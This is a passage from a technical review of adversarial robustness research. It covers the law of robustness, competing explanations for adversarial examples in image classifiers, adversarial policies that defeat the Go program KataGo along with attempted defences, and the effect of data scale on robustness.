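Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on the MNIST handwritten digits. In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million if every pixel counts as a dimension.

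The pixels of a digit are far from independent, so "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" replaces d with an "effective dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Published estimates put this slightly above 10 for MNIST. The paper allows a range of 15 to 150, which gives about 1 to 10 million parameters. That is closer to the experiments than the 60,000 from counting equations, but the jump to 90% in those experiments came at less than a quarter of the lower figure. Since the law ignores constant factors, the comparison neither confirms nor refutes it.

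For ImageNet they estimated that robust models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the networks trained for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion. Perhaps, they suggested, robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension:

| Data | Images | Effective dimension | nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, range used | 60,000 | 15–150 | 0.9–9 million |
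| ImageNet, range implied by the estimate | 14 million | about 700–7,000 | 10–100 billion |
| ImageNet, published dimension | 14 million | about 40 | 560 million |
| Usual ImageNet benchmark, published dimension | 1.28 million | about 40 | 51 million |

At the published dimension, the networks of 2021 were already large enough to fit the data smoothly. There is some reason to use a higher dimension, because for isoperimetry a d-dimensional sphere of radius r counts as having d/r² dimensions, so 40 dimensions at a radius of 0.2 would count as 1,000. But nobody has measured the radius for ImageNet, and the two defensible choices of dimension differ by a factor of more than ten.

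Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative and list other mismatches. The experiments limited the largest change to any pixel, while the theorem uses straight-line distance. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on new images, which the law does not cover. Finally, the label noise in MNIST has no obvious value, so Bubeck and Sellke used the error rate of good models, which is a few percent.

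A model can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. If training stops once the error reaches the noise level, the theorem gives no lower bound on L. Early stopping was the best remedy Rice and colleagues found for robust overfitting. The recent CIFAR-10 networks trained on each generated image only once also have little opportunity to fit its noise, so comparing their size with nd may not be relevant.

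### From steepness to the decision boundary

Because L is the steepest slope anywhere, a function could satisfy the law with one steep region that contains no inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data even when its average squared slope is exponentially small. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) add that L can mislead for classifiers, since multiplying a classifier's score by 100 multiplies L by 100 without changing any prediction.

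They replaced L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Their theorem covers finite sets of classifiers on isoperimetric data. Here p is redefined as the logarithm of the number of classifiers and must be at least n. If a classifier's training error is below the lowest true error in the set by a fixed margin, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With p near n, this is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072. For comparison, typical inputs are more than 1 apart. Keeping the average distance from shrinking as d grows again requires p of order nd.

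This version is more informative about attacks because it implies that small classifiers fitting noisy labels have boundaries close to *typical* inputs. For infinite sets, such as networks with real-valued weights, von Berg and colleagues needed a different measure, based on how strongly the score favours one class. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures rose with network width.

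### When training misses the smooth solution

A network with nd parameters may be able to fit the data smoothly, but training still has to find the right weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It proves that, for certain data, ordinary training converges to a fragile network however wide the network is, even though robust ones exist.

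Their illustration has d training inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate equal to √d, at a different position for each input. Half have label +1 and half −1. Both of the following networks output exactly the right label on every training input:

$$f_{\text{robust}}(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{d}\,x_j\cdot x-1\Big),\qquad f_{\text{fragile}}(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x_j\cdot x\Big).$$

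In the robust network, the −1 keeps each unit off unless the input is close to that unit's training example. An attacker has to move an input by at least √d/2 (27.7 for d = 3,072) to change its class.

In the fragile network, all the other units are exactly at the point of switching on. Adding 4/d times the sum of all the negative examples to an input with label +1 makes each of the d/2 negative units contribute −4/d. Together they contribute −2, so the output falls from +1 to −1. The length of this change is only 2√2, about 2.8, in any dimension.

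Training favours the second kind of network because its weights are smaller. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, a logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the direction of the weights settles at a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Vardi and colleagues proved that under their conditions every such stationary point is fragile. The same change, either added or subtracted, fools the network on every training example. This change depends only on the training data, so it also fools every other two-layer network that training could reach from those data.

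The theorem covers at most about d/3 examples if the inputs are orthogonal, and far fewer if they are random, so it does not cover the illustration, which has d examples. Experiments with random labels went beyond this limit, using d up to 1,000 and as many as d^1.5 examples. One shared change much smaller than √d still flipped the predictions on at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units, with n equal to d, made almost no difference. At d = 1,000 the widest of these networks has 8nd weights, so a lack of parameters did not cause the failure.

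The theorem does not cover adversarial training, which directly penalises fragile solutions and under which larger networks usually become more robust. The training method also matters in simplified models. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) reports, in its survey of related work, that Bombari and colleagues found in 2023 that "random features" models, which train only their last layer, stay sensitive at every size. Another simplified model in the same analysis became robust once p was of order nd.

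### Data without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the assumption and required only that inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The bound weakens to order √(n/p), without the factor d. They conclude that p of order n may be enough for smooth fitting on general data, and note that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

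However, a weaker lower bound doesn't prove that smaller models suffice. It covers more distributions, including easy ones, and the requirement of nd parameters still holds for isoperimetric data. Wu and colleagues present their result as a proof of a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that L is at least of order √(n/k) for two-layer networks with k neurons. But such a network has about kd parameters, so their bound is smaller than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

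Peter studied an intermediate case, data for which smooth functions deviate from their average somewhat more often than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most 61n. For larger models, Peter's bound falls to about n√d/p, so a constant L requires only n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.8 million parameters instead of 154 million, so the required model size depends heavily on the exact form of the concentration assumption.

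Wu and colleagues proved a second bound, that L is at least of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. As the number of points n in a bounded space grows, some fall within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and a function that fits their conflicting noisy labels must be steep between them. Wu and colleagues infer that very large training sets can harm robustness, and suggest using fewer examples in some cases.

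At realistic sizes, the bound offers little support for that advice. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004. Even if the effective dimension were 40, n^(1/d) would reach 10 only at 10^40 examples. The constants in the theorem then divide this value by at least 768. Additional images have also been one of the main sources of higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Robust error on new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the law and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches it through the gap between attacked error on new data and attacked error on the training set, where attacked error is the largest squared error within distance ρ of an input.

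Let T be the ordinary training error. An attacker who moves an input by ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, so the attacked training error is at most (√T + Lρ)². On new data no model can predict the noise in the labels, so the error there is at least σ². Hence

$$\text{gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{T}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. The guaranteed gap without an attacker is larger, 0.21, so the inequality describes how fitting noise harms generalisation and does not show that attacks make generalisation harder.

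More and colleagues then bounded the gap from above by how well L-Lipschitz functions can match random signs, and again obtained a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d). When they considered only functions with small attacked error, the order of their bound depended on ρ. This dependence appears to come from the proof method, since the bound of Wu and colleagues already applies to every function that fits below the noise level, and the new bound is never of higher order. Neither version includes the number of parameters, so how model size affects robust error on new data remains largely open.

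### Extra examples in a prompt

Language models can also learn from examples in their prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, asked how many more such examples a model needs when an attacker shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. They analysed a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention that solves linear regression problems. Its worst-case error is at most

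$$\text{error without attack}\;+\;C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;+\;C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}\;+\;O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m, the width of each attention head, stands for model capacity.

They conclude from this that the number of extra examples grows as ρ². But the bound gives that rate only for weak attacks, and only if we ignore its second term, which adding examples does not reduce. The benefit of capacity also depends on the assumption that the model's sensitivity falls as √(d/m).

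The synthetic experiment supports the claim more directly. For five capacities and attack strengths up to 1.5, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest number of examples that kept the error at a fixed target, and fitted the increase as a multiple of ρ²:

| Capacity m | Extra examples per unit of ρ² |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,195 |
| 32 | 972 |
| 64 | 832 |
| 128 | 737 |
| 256 | 675 |

In this setting, an attack makes extra examples necessary, but a larger model needs fewer of them. Increasing capacity sixteenfold reduced the number of extra examples by about 44%. Each doubling helped less than the one before, with a 19% reduction from the first and 8% from the last.

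## Experiments on why adversarial examples exist

Theorems about data, computation and model size describe what robustness requires, but not what an attack changes in an ordinary image classifier. Researchers have proposed several answers and tested them experimentally. The answers partly overlap, but they differ on whether more training data would help.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

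Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work because networks have learned patterns that do predict the label. A photograph of a cat contains ears and whiskers, but it may also contain faint pixel patterns that are more common in photographs of cats than in others. Ordinary training favors anything that helps predict the label, so the network uses both. An attacker can then fool the network by altering only the faint patterns.

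In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{z\in U(x)} y\, f(z)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only correct information:

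1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each class a fixed wrong class. Attack every training image, with a very small change, until the classifier gives the wrong class.
3. Relabel the image with that wrong class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learned from their visible shape would call dogs cats in the test and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A network trained on a second version, in which the wrong class was chosen at random for each image, scored 63.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 64.4% for the first version and 87.9% for the second. The perturbations therefore contained information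 about the classes, and this information carried over to new photographs.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features instead. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until its activations in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. A network trained on the resulting images in the ordinary way had substantial robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data.

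The explanation also covers attacks that transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar faint patterns. Of five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

An attack might leave weak traces of ordinary, visible features in the image, and the new network could learn from those. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-label version, so part of the 63.3% may not come from fragile features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure.) It reached only 6.81% when trained on the fixed-label version, which is worse than guessing,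 so the objection does not hold for the 43.7% result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the whole training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. The labels came from a trained network, so learning from them partly copies that network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this explanation restates their own hypothesis, because copying a network's features produces accuracy on new images only if those features are useful.

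The most informative objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built attacks that contain no useful features. The method changes an image so that one network gives the wrong class while ten others, trained separately, still give the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label to the next class, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

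| Attack | Fools its target | Also fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the attacked images, correct labels | The same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fools its target almost as often as PGD does, but its examples fool almost no other network, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the correct labels. So some adversarial examples exploit accidents of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed otherwise. They claim only that attacks on useful features would still work if those accidents were fixed. The PGD row also qualifies their original result, because at this attack strength the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation. When the perturbation was limited by straight-line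 distance instead, the network followed the perturbation more often (33.2% against 27.3%).

Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise when the data have no fragile features. In his example, each image is all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. On a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its classification of almost every test image, though the network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. This result is consistent with the law of robustness, in which fitting noisy labels makes a function steep. Cleaner labels or earlier stopping would solve the problem in this case.

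*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later challenged the claim that non-robust features are useful. Li and colleagues trained networks on sets with only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary supervised learning and three self-supervised methods. They then divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with normal CIFAR-10 images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features, although the results of Ilyas and colleagues imply a ratio of 0.82 for non-robust features under supervised learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. The non-robust features came from supervised networks, which may favour supervised learning, but the robust features also came from supervised networks and still worked well with the other methods. Li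 and colleagues also found that the supposedly robust training set gives only limited robustness under AutoAttack, which weakens the companion experiment more than the relabelling one.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

If networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, they should be less accurate without them, and robust image classifiers do make more mistakes on unaltered images than standard ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in one simple model.

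Each input in the model has one strong value and d weak ones. The strong value equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak value is Gaussian noise of variance 1 around ηy, with η = 3/√d. For d = 3,072, η is only 0.054, so a single weak value gives almost no information about y, but the average of all d has the same sign as y 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each value by 2η, or about 0.11, moves the centre of every weak value from ηy to −ηy. A classifier that relies on the average then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. One that uses only the strong value keeps 95% with or without an attack, because a change of 0.11 cannot turn +1 into −1. No classifier can do well on both counts. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then

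$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof relies on the attack making the weak values of a positive input look exactly like those of a negative one. An attacked positive input with a correct strong value is therefore indistinguishable from a clean negative input with a wrong one. Any classifier must give both the same label, which is correct for only one of them. Inputs with a correct strong value make up 95% of attacked inputs, and inputs with a wrong one make up 5% of clean inputs, so each percentage point of clean accuracy given up gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

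Sample size does not appear in the argument, so even unlimited data would not help. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough data gives both kinds of accuracy. The results differ because the attackers differ in strength relative to the signal. If the attacker in the model of Tsipras and colleagues could change each value by only η/2, the classifier that uses the average would still have 93% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes no classifier is both robust and very accurate, whereas people seem to be both when they classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution, where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training finds a perfect one.

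Two papers argue that adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean data because there is too little training data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a curve-fitting example in which the robust solution is shaped like a staircase. With few training points, the robustly trained model fits badly away from those points. The gap in clean error between robust and standard training shrinks as the training set grows, and self-training on unlabelled points removes most of it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training eliminates the trade-off in noiseless linear regression.

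Experiments on images don't settle whether adversarial training loses accuracy because of fragile features or too little data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. The benefit shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss, which is the opposite of what happens in the staircase example. But Carmon and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding unlabelled images. Model size may matter too. According to *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021), Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve generalisation in models with more parameters than they need and harm it in smaller ones. Photographs could easily contain fragile features and also be too few, in which case more data would recover part of the lost accuracy.

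### More features than dimensions

Another explanation is that adversarial examples come from how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The features rarely interfere with each other because a typical input contains only a few of them, but an attacker can activate many slightly at once so that the interference adds up.

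A small calculation gives the size of the effect. Store 100 features as directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions. For an average feature, the squared overlaps with the other 99 must add up to at least 100/20 − 1 = 4. An attacker who changes those 99 features by a total straight-line distance r can therefore shift the reading of the remaining feature by about 2r without touching it. In 100 dimensions all the directions could be perpendicular, and the same attack would do nothing. (Networks can suppress small false readings with a threshold, which this calculation ignores.)

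Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on a toy network of this size, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\top}Wx+b\big).$$

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked them by changing inputs by one tenth of the average input length. The rarer the features, the more of them each network stored in its units and the more vulnerable it became. The one exception was a temporary gain in robustness when networks began to store features in opposite pairs.

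Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so this test alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem with the reverse test. They trained new networks on the same kinds of data, half of it adversarially perturbed, and these networks stored fewer features per unit. The ordinary networks they compared had about twice as much overlap between features on average. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

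Real networks are harder to test because nobody has a list of their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to compare ResNet-18 image classifiers adversarially trained at different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and Gorton and Lewis took a low reconstruction error as a sign of little superposition. More robust classifiers had lower errors. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the weaker fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

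Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but the theory of non-robust features suggests one. A network that no longer uses fragile features has fewer features to store. Robustness would then reduce superposition, even if superposition hadn't caused the original vulnerability. Testing which of these explanations is right would require changing superposition directly in a real network, which they had no way to do.

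In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested how narrowing one layer of a network affects its adversarial robustness. They began with an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be recomputed after any attack, so an attack that changes the true class does not count as a success. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With only two hidden units, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

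They also derived the best attack from the overlaps between classes and found that PGD's perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for superposition because the network is linear, so the predicted direction is just the gradient that PGD follows, whether or not features overlap. The transfer results are stronger evidence. Networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently when the input values were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When evidence for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

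In experiments on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. An attack that changed the predicted label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between such side effects and the overlaps between classes in the final layer was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. In networks without the extra layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

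Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough dimensions in their last layer to represent ten classes separately, yet they have almost no robust accuracy. Overlap between classes in that layer therefore cannot be the main reason attacks on them succeed, though overlap between features in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

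### Classes that include almost any image

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class. For "cat", this is every possible image, meaningful or not, to which the network gives a cat probability above 90%. If this manifold fills most of the space of images, every photograph of a dog has a "cat" image very close to it.

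To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keeping pixel values within the permitted range, until it passes 90%. They then measure in two ways how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It equals 20 if the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away in a share 1.1^(−d) of cases, which is 15% for d = 20 and practically zero for d = 500. This measure gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

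| Images of one class | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

The neighbour method gives about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, has the same problem. The set of images it matches to "a photo of a bedroom" has more than 135,000 dimensions, about as many as the set it matches to a string of random letters.

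If this is why attacks succeed, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%, and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to lower it. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend. Sets with fewer dimensions were also farther from random noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs and deer. But the relation is loose in places. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class.

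Part of the correlation probably comes from the sampling method. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the ordinary network's. A tiny change to noise makes an ordinary network 90% confident, so its samples keep the spread of the noise they started from. A robust network requires a larger change, which reduces that spread. The results on dimension and distance are therefore not independent evidence. The human figure is also limited because it comes from collections of photographs, rather than from asking people which of all possible images they would confidently call a cat.

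In a simplified calculation, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as an ellipsoid and find that its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises to 3,072. A standard attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3. High dimension brings the classes closer together in this model, but not nearly close enough for such an attack to succeed. No one has yet reduced the set's dimension directly to test whether that improves robustness.

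### What the explanations predict about more data

Several of these explanations can hold at once. Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling experiment through superposition. They propose that an attack activates mixtures of useful features, so a network trained on attacked images learns something useful. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's fragility depends on how the network stores it. If crowding causes fragility, a network with more room to store features and the same training data should be less vulnerable, unless it fills that room with more features. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute fragility to patterns in the photographs, which predicts that the extra room would leave the network just as vulnerable.

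More data would help most if vulnerability came from overfitting, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares. It would not remove non-robust features, because more photographs only make these faint but real patterns easier to learn. This fits Carmon and colleagues' finding that extra images improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training. The number of examples also has no direct effect on superposition, which depends on how many features a network stores and how much room it has for them. Salvatore and colleagues expect some benefit from more data, because they think training on generated images brings a network's classes closer to the real data.

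## Whether larger and stronger systems become robust

The experiments on why adversarial examples exist mostly used small image classifiers, which make mistakes even without an attacker. More capable systems might be robust because they are better at their tasks. The law of robustness offers some support for this idea, since larger models can fit their data more smoothly. Researchers have tested the idea on Go programs that play far better than any person, image models trained on up to 22 billion pictures, and language models with up to 14 billion weights.

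### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

The board game Go should be one of the easiest settings in which to achieve robustness. An attacker can only make legal moves, so researchers don't have to choose a perturbation set or check whether an attack has changed the right answer. Perfect play would leave nothing to exploit, so strength and robustness don't conflict in principle. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, also learns by playing against itself, which should expose its weaknesses.

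Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

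The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Each opponent it trained started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained opponent would lose every game against the full program, so it started against older, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

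The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Once KataGo had a hard-coded rule against early passing, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different attack. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

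This opponent is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misevaluates. A Go expert on the team learned to do the same by studying the game records, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without help from a computer. The trained opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would be expected to win none of these games.

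More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but not robust. The opponent still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original opponent soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new versions, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

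In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In the first, the program and its opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer.

| System | Win rate of earlier attacks | Win rate of newly trained attacks |
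|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence against rings | – | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo trained on ring positions | 0% | up to 92%; 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | up to 90%; 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

After training on ring positions, KataGo was still vulnerable to other variants of the ring, and retraining the old opponent to find one took 8% of the computation spent on the defence. A different opponent exploited an unrelated weakness. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating a position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. This opponent won 91% of games at 512 visits.

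In the nine-round defence, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. In each round it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new opponent that had never trained against the intermediate versions. This opponent used less than 5% of the defended program's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence had made attacks harder. But the opponent from the ninth round, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

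Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer to test whether the weakness arises because convolutional networks judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings. With 32,768 visits, the new program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to opponents that used rings, and the original opponent occasionally beat it without retraining, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers now suspect that self-play is responsible, though they have not tested this, because a program whose only opponent has the same blind spots may rarely reach the positions that reveal them.

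Defending against a known attack therefore takes little computation, and so does finding a new one. In the nine-round defence, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the program, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from. Training on those attacks also did surprisingly little to protect it against the next one. The variants of the ring look much alike to people and are equally easy for them to stop, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The networks needed new examples for each variant, so their lack of robustness was partly a lack of data efficiency.

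Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or training against a population of opponents. They also point out that the attacker had the advantage of a fixed target. A program that kept learning while an attacker searched for its weaknesses might be much harder to beat.

### Image models trained on up to 22 billion pictures

Go programs learn from games they generate themselves, while image models learn from collections of images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether larger collections make image models more robust. It compared 36 existing models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on altered ImageNet photographs. The alterations included changes of colour and contrast, semi-transparent geometric patterns, added objects, noise and blur, and artistic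 renditions of the same kinds of object.

Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of images that a model first classifies correctly and then gets wrong after the change. Across the 36 models, the average rate fell with the number of training images x as

$$\text{attack success rate (in \%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x .$$

By this formula, ten times the data lowers the attack success rate by about 3.2 percentage points, for example from 33% to 30%. In the same kind of fit for model size, the figure for ten times as many weights is 13.4 points. Over the full range of data, an 18,000-fold increase, the formula's rate falls from 36% to 23%, so the added data prevents about a third of the successful attacks.

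Even that overstates the effect of data, because the models trained on more images also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the data was associated with a gain of only 0.46 points, and ten times the size with a gain of 12.5. Over the full range of dataset sizes, the effect of data comes to about two points. The joint fit may understate that effect, since it compares models that also differ in architecture and training method. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

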